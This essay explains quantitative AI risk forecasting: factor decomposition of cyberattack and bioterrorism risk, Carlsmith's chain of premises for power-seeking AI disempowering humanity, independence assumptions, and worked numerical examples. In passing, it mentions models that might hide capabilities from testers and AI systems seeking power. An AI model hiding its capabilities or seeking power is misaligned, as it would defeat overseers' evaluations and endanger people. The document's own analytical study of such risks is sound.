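An expert who gives a single estimate, such as 1.5%, has implicitly weighed how many people want to cause the harm, how many of them could, and what would stop them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI ask about each of these factors separately in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They have applied their six-step method mainly to cyberattacks.

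They begin by choosing scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Their categories allow 560 combinations, which they cut down using past incidents and plausibility. For each remaining scenario they identify four factors, namely the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They estimate these first for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then choose benchmarks that bear on the factors, ask experts how each factor would change as AI solved harder benchmark tasks, and combine the answers. The expected damage is the product of the four factors, as in this invented example:

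| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 240 | ×1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 10 | ×2 |
| Probability of success | 10% | 15% | ×1.5 |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2.2 million | ×1.1 |
| Expected damage per year | $200 million | $792 million | ×3.96 |

The damage nearly quadruples even though no single factor more than doubles. Someone who considered only whether AI makes an attack more likely to succeed would count the 1.5-fold increase in the chance of success but miss the other factors.

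Murray and colleagues link the factors to benchmarks by naming a task and asking experts to suppose it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve. The experts then estimate, for instance, how likely a criminal group with full access to that system would be to complete one step of an attack. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the researchers interpolate between the answers. Each expert gives a best guess and a plausible range, discusses the estimates with the other experts, and revises them.

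The researchers combine these ranges using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each round, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. The results show how likely the damage is to exceed any given amount. Each round uses only one expert because a person who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. Mixing experts would let high and low values cancel out and make the overall range too narrow.

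Incident records and past cases constrain the estimates for attacks without AI. In one check, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the check involved only one person and no estimates of AI's effect. There is much less evidence for the link from benchmarks to real attacks. The novices in the laboratory trial gained little from models chosen for their high scores on biology benchmarks. Murray and colleagues consider studies of people working with AI more comprehensive evidence, but they chose benchmarks because such studies are expensive and soon out of date.

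The researchers acknowledge other weaknesses in their method. Its ranges reflect uncertainty about average values but not how much damage varies from one attack to the next, so it probably understates the worst outcomes. It also ignores the possibility that a higher success rate would attract more attackers. If testers fail to bring out everything a model can do, or the model hides some of it, every estimate will be too low. A single scenario can also take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers have tried using language models instead. The models' estimates agreed closely with those of one of two human groups.

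The method produces testable predictions. One model implies a substantial rise in a type of ransomware attack once AI systems achieve near-perfect scores on BountyBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security firms to notice.

Epidemics started by lone attackers have no comparable record. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti estimates their probability from the number of people at various levels of training, the share with the necessary skills, the chance that someone stops them, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic. He uses a sixth factor, the number of deaths, to estimate the expected toll. In his scenario of capable AI without further safeguards, the number of people able to carry out such an attack rises about elevenfold, but the yearly risk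 rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because most of the people who gain this ability are in groups whose members he considers less likely to try.

His 90% interval for the 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15%, which is also his central estimate without AI, to 13%. The historical record can't narrow this range much. Fifty years without such an epidemic would have a probability of 61% if the yearly risk were 1%, and 93% if it were 0.15%. Such a record would therefore favour the lower figure by only about 1.5 to 1, and it wouldn't show how AI changes the risk.

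The table shows Righetti's results beside those of the surveys. The harms differ somewhat because he considers only lone attackers, while the surveys cover human-caused outbreaks more broadly.

| Source | Condition | Starting risk per year | Risk given the condition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | AI matches the top virology team | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 |
| Williams and colleagues | Half of non-experts can synthesise influenza | 0.3% | 1.25% | 4.2 |
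| Williams and colleagues | The same, with both safeguards | 0.3% | 0.4% | 1.3 |
| Parry and colleagues | 25% of novices succeed with AI, 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | AI teaches laboratory skills and helps with planning | 0.15% | 1.0% | 7 |
| Righetti's eleven reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 |

Apart from the row with safeguards, the estimated increase ranges from two to seven times. The agreement between these estimates is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. Righetti also co-authored the Williams survey and the novice trial, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run his review. The people involved have read much of the same evidence and discussed it with one another.

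A shorter chain comes from Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, who borrow methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Murray and colleagues quote their formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused).

A compute-based forecast supplies the formula's first factor, and the product of the other two is the conditional risk. If misuse has a 5% probability and then leads to the harm 10% of the time, the conditional risk is 0.5%. The formula is meant for misuse, so a harm that begins with an accident or with a system acting against its users' wishes needs a different second factor.

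Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors choose broad probability bands, often spanning a factor of ten, because they think exact probabilities for unprecedented events give a false impression of precision. Assessors must also record their assumptions and the safeguards in place. Bands represent the uncertainty better, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If two quantities are each uncertain by a factor of ten, their product is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. The forecaster also still has to choose an average before combining branches.

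### Chaining premises for harms without precedent

Forecasters have no record of past attempts by AI systems to disempower humanity from which to estimate the risk. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) instead breaks the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity by 2070 into premises and gives a probability for each, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability |
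|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, such as more than $1 trillion | 65% |
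| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value (from 40% to 46%, for example) would be enough to double the product, so the new estimate need not reflect a large change of mind.

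Compute affects the estimate through the first premise, which gives a 65% probability that such systems will be feasible by 2070. Dividing the product by 65% gives a risk of 7.9%, conditional on feasibility. A forecaster could keep that figure and multiply it by a different probability of feasibility for each compute branch. The risk would be 7.1% in a branch where that probability was 90%, and 2.4% where it was 30%.

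This substitution probably understates the risk from an early arrival, because Carlsmith's 7.9% averages over all the arrival dates he thought possible. Systems that arrive in 2030 would have forty years to cause a catastrophe before his 2070 deadline, while systems that arrive in 2068 would have two. His later premises may also depend on the speed of progress, since he lists extra computing power among the resources a power-seeking system could use and thinks rapid progress would leave people less time to correct failures.

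There is much more evidence about some premises than others. Trends in compute and capability constrain the first, and companies' efforts to build autonomous agents are good evidence for the second. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks the argument into narrower claims. One is that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are in training or in use, which researchers can look for in existing models. Researchers have nothing comparable to observe for the step from damaging incidents to permanent disempowerment.

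Carlsmith calls his own estimate "highly-unstable" and warns that he is assigning subjective probabilities to loosely defined claims. Multiplying a long chain of conditional probabilities, as he does, may also understate the risk. His estimate covers only one route to catastrophe, so it should not be used as an estimate of the total risk from AI, which also includes deliberate misuse.

Carlsmith's 7.9% already accounts for society's likely response, whereas Righetti's 1.0% leaves out further safeguards. When Carlsmith judges whether power-seeking would end in disempowerment, he allows for product recalls, new laws and international agreements after early failures. A forecaster who expects strict regulation should therefore lower Righetti's figure, but she should lower Carlsmith's only if she expects more regulation than he did.

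### Imagining losses and updating in use

These estimates cover only harms that somebody thought to ask about. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a way to find other harms. The proposal is modeled on a US terrorism insurance program that has insurers estimate their losses from a detailed, hypothetical attack on Atlanta. In the AI version, one team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, and insurance underwriters estimate how often such an event would occur and what it would cost. An agency adds the results to a running total, publishes them and commissions the next account.

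Suppose underwriters expect an event that causes $200 billion in losses to happen once in 200 years, which adds $1 billion a year to the expected loss. An analyst who relies on past events, and has only a 30% chance of thinking of this one, misses $700 million of that on average. A forecaster estimating the risk of harm above a threshold should keep frequency and severity separate, because many small losses could add up to the same $1 billion a year without any of them crossing the threshold.

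Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently. This is sensible because each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, and its writer is badly placed to notice the drop in probability. They admit that the loss estimates are not checked against reality. Their mathematical treatment assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero and so only make the total less precise. If underwriters all misjudge AI in the same direction, further rounds will not correct the error.

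*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) addresses the risk from a system already in use. Its method predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings, compares the prediction with what happens, and uses any surprise to update estimates of the risk from the system's data, hardware and model. The operator can then restrict whichever component looks riskiest. Banerjee and Raju treat the three-way split as a practical way to allocate risk and do not claim that the components cause harm independently. An operator might use such a method to notice that a system has become more dangerous. A forecaster could use the updated estimates to revise a conditional risk as 2030 approaches, but not to make the first estimate, because the system being forecast does not exist yet.

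## The independence assumptions and how to check them

The forecaster now has a probability for each compute branch, a chance that AI reaches the capability in each branch, and a risk of harm once it does. People sometimes object to combining these figures because compute, capability and harm all affect one another. The law of total probability allows for that. For branches B, a capability K and a harm H that cannot happen without K,

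P(H) = Σ P(B) × P(K | B) × P(H | K, B),

where Σ means adding up over the branches. Like any chain of conditional probabilities, the formula is exact however closely the three are related.

The forecaster assumes independence only when she replaces a conditional probability with a simpler one, such as by using the same risk of harm in every branch. This shortcut requires fewer judgements but can raise or lower the forecast.

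### Whether the speed of arrival matters

*Screening off* is the assumption that once the forecaster knows what capability AI has reached, the compute and data behind it tell her nothing more about the harm:

P(H | K, B) = P(H | K).

The opening example relied on this by putting harm at 10% in both branches. Safeguards take time to build, though, so suppose the true figures are 12% after fast growth and 4% after slow growth. With the example's other numbers, the overall risk is

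0.6 × 50% × 12% + 0.4 × 10% × 4% = 3.60% + 0.16% = 3.76%.

A single figure for harm can still produce this total, but it has to be 11.1%, because 88% of the chance of reaching the capability comes from the fast branch. An expert who imagines AI arriving gradually would answer 4%, and the forecast would drop to 1.4%. The 11.1% figure is also correct only for the original weights. If the forecaster later cuts the probability of fast growth to 0.3, using 11.1% gives a forecast of 2.4% instead of the correct 2.1%.

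The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* has an equation for how danger depends on speed. The hazard, meaning the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not happened yet, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × F′] × e^(−S).

Here F is capability, F′ is how fast it is rising, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. The h term is the danger from using models of that capability, and the k term is the danger from training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet. With the model's illustrative numbers, a year of safety research at the normal rate raises S by 1.03, which multiplies the hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. So if AI reaches a given capability a year later, using AI of that capability is about a third as dangerous per month.

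Slower progress can also add danger, because models at each capability level stay in use for longer. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which describes a companion model, the danger from training depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast, because doubling the pace doubles that danger per month but halves the number of months. Slower progress is therefore safer only if the safety knowledge gained in the extra time reduces danger by more than the longer exposure adds, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces it.

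Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI can do and people's ability to control it, which widens whenever capability grows faster than control. They add that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, since safeguards may still have some margin.

Screening off can also fail because the capability threshold is too coarse. In the forecaster's branches, AI counts as capable once its time horizon passes 2,000 hours. Among the futures that pass this threshold, her bell curves imply a typical horizon in late 2030 of about 4,500 hours in the slow branch and about 100,000 hours in the fast one. The growth rate therefore still helps to predict harm, because it indicates how far past the threshold AI has probably gone.

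To check the independence assumption, a forecaster can ask an expert to suppose that AI has just passed the capability threshold, and then ask whether the risk would differ if getting there had taken six years instead of two. If it would, the forecaster needs a separate risk estimate for each branch. If the difference arises only because the threshold is too coarse, the forecaster can use narrower capability bands instead.

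### Compute and data with a common cause

A forecaster who uses two drivers may be tempted to treat them as independent:

P(fast compute and ample data) = P(fast compute) × P(ample data).

Investment is an obvious reason to doubt that compute and data grow independently, since the same money can pay for chips and for new training material. There is little direct evidence about data, but Whitfill and colleagues think growth in compute and research staff could plausibly slow together because the same thing drives both. If the two slowed equally, halving compute growth would halve the growth of the time horizon, even in the version of their model that includes staff.

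Suppose investment is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it is strong, fast compute and ample data each have an 80% chance, and if it is weak, each has a 20% chance. Each therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying these as if they were independent gives a 25% chance of both. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 34%.

How much this matters depends on how the drivers combine. Let the risk be 8% with both fast compute and ample data, 2% with only one of them and 1% with neither. The shortcut then gives an overall risk of 3.25%, but the true risk is 3.70%. The difference is

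(0.34 − 0.25) × (8% − 2% − 2% + 1%) = 0.45%.

The second bracket measures how much the combined effect of the two drivers exceeds the sum of their separate effects. If the effects just added up, the bracket would be zero and the dependence would not change the overall risk. If ample data could make up for slow compute, the bracket might be negative, and the shortcut would overstate the risk.

Compute growth can also make data scarcer, because larger training runs use up text faster. The forecaster can't work out how the two are related from past figures either, because both have risen for years, and two rising series look correlated even when they are unrelated. It is easier to ask for the probability of ample data twice, once assuming fast compute growth and once assuming slow growth. Using both answers removes the error of assuming independence and requires one extra judgement. If investment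 also affects the harm directly, she should condition on investment itself.

### Feedback on compute

Exogeneity is the hardest of these assumptions to defend. In *Exogeneity*, Engle, Hendry and Richard found that economists had no unambiguous definition of the term. They separated several meanings, each suited to a different use.

Compute is *weakly exogenous* if a researcher can estimate how capability responds to it without also modelling how developers decide how much to buy. This condition fails if developers buy more chips when they privately expect their algorithms to improve. The chips and the better algorithms then arrive together, and the researcher attributes the capability gains from both to compute.

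*Strong exogeneity* adds the condition that past capability doesn't help predict compute once the researcher has accounted for compute's own past. A forecaster who fixes a path for compute up to 2030 and then predicts capability from that path relies on strong exogeneity.

Revenue is the most direct breach of independence because it pays for chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts revenue growth at frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold when he wrote in 2026. Part of that acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth could speed up even if neither company's growth did.

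Fear of AI can slow compute growth. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in AI development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed. New laws and the local votes against data centers could also slow construction.

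This kind of feedback can even reverse the apparent relationship between compute and risk. Suppose compute growth is equally likely to start out fast or slow, and the harm follows in 10% of the fast cases and 2% of the slow ones. Suppose also that the harm always halts construction. A forecaster who sorts futures by their average growth up to 2030 will find no harm in the fast branch and a risk of 10.9% in the slow branch, because the halt lowers average growth and puts every harmful future in the slow branch. The overall risk is 6% however she sorts them. She can avoid the reversal if she defines each branch by how compute grows before any harm occurs.

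### AI that speeds up AI research

AI can also speed up its own development by helping researchers. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that some economic models predict that automating AI research would compress many years of progress into months. The best evidence on the current size of this effect is METR's later assessment of Anthropic.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the METR team examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The public evidence that progress has roughly doubled in pace comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express quotes METR's estimate that scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica reports that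 the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is only 1.4 when the data include other companies' models.

Employees report much larger gains. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff reported for an earlier model a few months before. If research as a whole had become 12 times as fast, the models would probably be improving more than twice as fast. Either the employees overestimate their gains or something, such as waiting for experiments to finish, holds the research back.

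METR lists ways its estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index focuses on tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look too large. But some growth rates have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated growth in AI's practical effects. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who is well informed but not independent, wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

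METR was confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration, so the feedback it measured seems to work mainly through better research methods. Training compute may therefore still be a reasonable outside driver, but effective compute is not, because it includes the algorithms that AI is helping to improve. The forecaster should also expect the link between compute and capability to change as AI does more of the research.

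If she ignores this feedback, she will forecast too little capability, especially in the fast branch, where AI becomes useful to researchers sooner. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how strong the effect could be. It covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, research becomes ten times as productive over that period and the advance takes 18 months, with half of the progress made in the last three. If research productivity stayed at its starting level, the advance would take 30 months. These numbers come from a scenario, so they don't show how long the real advance will take.

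Real forecasts have erred in the same direction. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's staff did not expect a large acceleration either. They found no significant bottleneck likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more details.

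Faster research does not by itself mean that today's models are dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

A statistician could test for feedback by checking whether past capability improves predictions of compute growth, but less than a decade of data from a few companies is too little for a reliable answer. The forecaster can instead ask compute experts whether they would change their branch weights if AI could do 200-hour tasks by mid-2027. If they would, the weights depend on capability.

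Ignoring the feedback from capability to compute causes less error in short forecasts, because a large data center takes about two years to build. A breakthrough in 2027 can add little compute before 2029. Over ten years, the feedback can matter a lot. Forecasters can account for it by dividing the forecast into periods and letting capability in one period change the branch weights in the next.

### Experts whose answers move together

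The forecaster can also go wrong when she combines several people's numbers. Suppose one expert puts the probability of the capability at 80% and the risk given the capability at 10%, while another answers 20% and 1%. Their overall forecasts are 8% and 0.2%, which average 4.1%. If the forecaster instead averages the probabilities and the risks separately and then multiplies the two averages, she gets 50% × 5.5% = 2.75%.

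To find the source of the gap, write each expert's probability as the group average x̄ plus a deviation a, and each expert's risk as the group average ȳ plus a deviation b. The expert's forecast is then

(x̄ + a)(ȳ + b) = x̄ȳ + x̄b + ȳa + ab.

Deviations from an average add up to zero, so the two middle terms disappear when she averages over the experts. What remains is

average of the products = product of the averages + average of ab.

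The average of ab is the *covariance*. Here, one expert is 0.3 above the average probability and 4.5 percentage points above the average risk, and the other is below both averages by the same amounts. Both products are 1.35 percentage points, so the covariance is also 1.35 points, which is the whole gap between 2.75% and 4.1%.

Multiplying the averages therefore gives too low a figure when people who expect AI sooner also consider it more dangerous. If the two experts swapped their risk estimates, the covariance would be negative, and their individual forecasts would average only 1.4%.

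The 2.75% is also the average over all four ways of pairing a probability with a risk. A forecaster who uses it assumes that whoever is right about the capability is no more likely than anyone else to be right about the harm. That is reasonable if AI forecasters supply the probabilities and biologists supply the risks. If the same people supply both, a general optimism or pessimism probably affects both answers, so the forecaster should multiply each person's numbers before averaging, as Murray and colleagues do in their simulations. She can check by calculating the answer both ways, which requires no new judgements.

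If the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, the average of n experts is about as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. With eleven experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. The average isn't necessarily too high or too low, but the forecaster should be much less sure of it than the number of experts suggests.

### Watching growth slow and making it slow

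The risk given slow compute growth can differ from the risk under a policy that slows it, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the *do-operator* to distinguish them. P(H | slow) is the risk in futures where compute happens to grow slowly, while P(H | do(slow)) is the risk if someone forces compute to grow slowly without changing the other causes of its growth.

The two differ when something else affects both compute growth and harm. In this invented example, that is the strength of the AI business:

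| AI business | Probability | Chance that growth is slow | Risk if slow | Risk if fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.4 | 90% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Strong | 0.6 | 20% | 2% | 5% |

The overall risk is 2.9%. When growth turns out slow, there is a 75% chance that the AI business is weak, so the risk is

P(H | slow) = 0.75 × 0.5% + 0.25 × 2% ≈ 0.9%.

A law that caps compute doesn't make the AI business any weaker beforehand. The chance of a weak business stays at 0.4, and

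P(H | do(slow)) = 0.4 × 0.5% + 0.6 × 2% = 1.4%.

An official who read 0.9% as the risk under a cap would expect the cap to cut the risk by 2.0 percentage points, when it would cut it by 1.5. If growth is often slow because of a war, though, the risk given slow growth will overstate the risk under a cap.

The adjustment works only if the forecaster has included every important common cause and the law affects the harm only through compute growth. She can't avoid these assumptions by asking experts for the risk "if a cap becomes law", because they may reasonably think governments would pass one only after a frightening accident. The question has to state what else has happened, or ask the experts to imagine a government that adopts the cap for unrelated reasons.

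People may also respond to the law itself, for example if a compute cap drives developers to work harder on algorithms. Economists call the condition that rules this out *super exogeneity*. It requires weak exogeneity, and it requires the relationship between driver and outcome to stay the same when a policy changes how the driver behaves. Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon (1998) discuss the condition in *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, along with the Lucas critique, the argument that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another because people change their behaviour in response.

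Rivals also respond to a slowdown. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a leading country and a follower that keeps racing. Two rules that slow the leader late in its development reduce the probability that the leader causes a catastrophe but raise the overall probability of one, because the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. The effect also depends on what the policy restricts. If research pauses but chips keep accumulating, the time a follower needs to reach the frozen frontier in secret falls from 12 months to less than six within two years. A single estimate for "slow AI progress" would not distinguish a pause on research from a cap on chips.

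An official can still use an ordinary conditional forecast to learn which trends to watch, and to lower her estimate of the risk if compute growth turns out to be slow. But to compare policies, she needs estimates of what each policy would do.

### What the remedies cost

Each remedy requires more judgements. The table shows how many separate probabilities are needed for three compute branches and one capability threshold, assuming no harm below the threshold. In the last row, capability in the first period affects compute growth in the second, and each period has a single risk of harm.

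| Forecast | Probabilities needed |
|---|---|
| One risk of harm for all branches | 6 |
| A separate risk for each branch | 8 |
| Everything also split by a strong or weak AI business | 17 |
| Two periods with feedback | 28 |

A *Bayesian network* reduces the number of probabilities a forecaster has to estimate. It is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. Suppose investment affects compute and data, both of those affect capability, and capability and compute affect harm. If each variable has two possible values, the network needs 13 probabilities, whereas an unrestricted model of the same five variables needs 31. The network needs fewer because some arrows are missing, and each missing arrow is an independence assumption that a critic can see and dispute. The number of probabilities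 for a variable still doubles with each two-valued cause the forecaster adds.

*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this method to misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its network has eleven propositions, five of which are starting assumptions. Each year's estimate comes from 10,000 runs of the network, with inputs drawn from a range of values. The resulting probability of an existential catastrophe is 1.7% by 2070 and 6.5% by 2100.

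The starting assumptions include a workable AGI design and affordable hardware, each with a 65% probability by 2070. The network has no arrow between them, so its probability of both is 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%. If the same advances produced both, the probability could be as high as 65%.

The essay's introductory example is misleading about where errors come from. It starts with a 30% chance that AGI is feasible and an 80% chance that someone builds it if it is, which gives 24%. It then adds a 60% chance of a strong incentive to build AGI. If AGI is feasible, the chance that someone builds it is 90% with the incentive and 5% without it, so the answer falls to about 17%. The essay attributes the higher figure to leaving out the incentive. But the new inputs imply a 56% chance that someone builds a feasible AGI, which contradicts the original 80%. If the 80% had been a sound average over both cases,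 leaving out the incentive would not have caused an error. Writing out the network is still useful because it exposes such contradictions.

Murray and colleagues also use a network for their cyberattack models. Where an attacker has two routes to a goal, with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they calculate the chance that at least one works as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

which is 75% if each is 50%. If the attacker's skill decides the success of both routes, the chance could be as low as 50%. The method allows for this by adding skill to the network as a common cause. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues leave out a term for routes that nobody has thought of, which makes the result too low.

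Arrows in a Bayesian network can't form a loop, so modeling feedback requires a separate copy of each variable for each time period. Neither of these networks has these copies. Murray and colleagues forecast only a year ahead, and a static network is easier to justify over that short a span.

More detail does not always improve a forecast. An expert who can barely judge one risk of catastrophe may have nothing useful to add when asked for three. Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly risk of a terrorist epidemic spans a factor of almost 90, so if the risks in the fast and slow branches differ by only a factor of 1.2, estimating them separately would add work and noise for very little gain. The forecaster can test an independence assumption by replacing it with the most extreme dependence she finds believable. If the overall risk hardly changes, she can keep the assumption and record it.

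A forecaster should test the independence assumptions together as well as one at a time, because several of the likely violations bias the forecast in the same direction, and errors that each look tolerable could add up to a large one. The forecast will be too low if experts picture AI arriving gradually, if the forecaster ignores AI's help with research, or if she averages away the views of people who expect AI to be both early and dangerous.

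## Combining the parts, with a worked example

A small forecast to the end of 2030 shows how the parts fit together. Its numbers are invented, and rounder than the estimates in earlier sections so that readers can check them by hand. The drivers are compute growth, which can be slow, medium or fast, and training data, which can be tight or ample. One capability threshold lies between the drivers and the harm.

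| Compute growth | Weight | Chance that data is ample | Chance of reaching threshold, tight data | Chance of reaching threshold, ample data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The forecaster puts the risk of harm at 4% if AI reaches the threshold and 0.5% if it doesn't. The 0.5% allows for harm from weaker systems.

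### Adding up the branches

She starts by averaging over data within each compute branch. With medium growth, the chance of reaching the threshold is

0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.40,

and the risk of harm in that branch is

0.40 × 4% + 0.60 × 0.5% = 1.9%.

She does the same for the other two branches, multiplies each risk by the branch's weight and adds up the results.

| Compute growth | Weight | Chance of reaching threshold | Risk in the branch | Contribution |
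|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.990% | 0.297% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.900% | 0.950% |
| Fast | 0.2 | 0.71 | 2.985% | 0.597% |
| Overall | 1.0 | 0.384 | | 1.844% |

The recombined forecast is 1.84%. Because the risk after the threshold is the same in every branch, she can check it with one calculation: 0.384 × 4% + 0.616 × 0.5% = 1.84%.

### Breaking the assumptions

Suppose she had ignored the link between compute and data and used the overall chance of ample data, 0.51, in every branch. The chance of reaching the threshold would fall from 0.384 to 0.377, and the risk from 1.84% to 1.82%. Forecasts of this kind are not precise to 0.02 percentage points, so in this example she could safely treat compute and data as independent.

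Screening off matters much more. Suppose the risk after the threshold is 2% with slow growth, 4% with medium growth and 8% with fast growth, because faster growth leaves less time to build safeguards. The overall risk rises to 2.33%, and half of it now comes from the fast branch, which has a weight of only 0.2. The forecaster should therefore spend more time on the fast-growth estimate than on the slow-growth one. If the 8% should be 16%, the forecast is too low by 1.1 percentage points, compared with less than 0.1 if the 2% should be 4%.

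The medium branch alone gives 1.9%. This is close to the correct figure of 1.84%, but only because the lower risk in the slow branch happens to offset the higher risk in the fast one. When the risk rises with growth, the medium branch still gives 1.9%, but the correct figure is 2.33%.

### When the compute forecast changes

Suppose chip orders fall, and an analyst changes the weights to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The forecaster replaces one column and adds up again:

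0.45 × 0.990% + 0.45 × 1.900% + 0.10 × 2.985% = 1.60%.

She doesn't need to change the data figures, because she stated them separately for each growth rate. The overall chance of ample data falls automatically from 0.51 to 0.475.

The same news has a larger effect if the risk after the threshold rises with growth. The forecast then falls from 2.33% to 1.76%, a drop of more than half a percentage point instead of a quarter. A forecaster who wrongly assumes screening off will therefore adjust her forecast too little after news about compute, even if her starting figure was about right.

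Either rerun is sound only if whatever cut the chip orders left the other columns unchanged.

### Continuous drivers and Monte Carlo simulation

Three growth rates only crudely approximate a continuous range. The earlier compute forecast was a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centered on 3.2-fold growth a year with a standard deviation of 0.46. A forecaster can use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws growth rates at random from that curve, instead of dividing the curve into branches.

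In one round the computer might draw 3.9-fold annual growth in compute, which means 7.9 doublings in four years. It then draws the ratio of time-horizon doublings to compute doublings, which the forecaster put at 1.3 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A ratio of 1.1 gives 8.6 horizon doublings, and an error of −0.5 in the starting horizon reduces this to 8.1. That is more than the 6.2 doublings AI needs to reach the 2,000-hour threshold, so the computer records a risk of 4%. In another round it might draw 2.1-fold growth, a ratio of 1.4 and an error of +0.1. The total is 6.1 doublings, just short of the threshold, so the computer records 0.5%.

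Over many rounds, AI reaches the threshold about 68% of the time, and the average recorded risk is 2.9%. That average is higher than the 1.84% in the three-branch example because the earlier estimates give AI a higher chance of reaching the threshold.

Using the central value of each input gives a different answer. Growth of 3.2-fold and a ratio of 1.3 produce 8.7 doublings, so AI would certainly reach the threshold and the risk would be 4%. If only the growth rate is fixed at 3.2-fold, the chance of reaching the threshold is 81%. It is well below that, at 68%, when growth also varies, because slow growth lowers the chance by more than fast growth raises it.

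The order of the draws matters when inputs are related. If ample data is more likely when growth is fast, the computer has to draw the growth rate first and then draw data from a distribution that depends on it. Someone who draws every input separately is assuming that the inputs are independent, perhaps without noticing.

With 10,000 rounds, the typical random error in the 2.9% forecast is less than 0.02 percentage points. It would be about ten times larger if the computer also drew at random whether the harm occurred, instead of recording its probability. Both errors are small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. If the central ratio were 1.0 instead of 1.3, the forecast would drop to 2.3%, and running more rounds would not reveal the mistake.

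### Missing branches and the multiple-stage fallacy

The three-branch example leaves out some futures. Suppose there is a 5% chance that governments in an arms race push compute growth far above the fast rate. In that branch, AI has a 95% chance of reaching the threshold, and the risk if it does is 15%, so the branch's overall risk is 14.3%. If the forecaster takes the 5% proportionally from the other branches, her overall forecast rises by about a third, from 1.84% to 2.47%.

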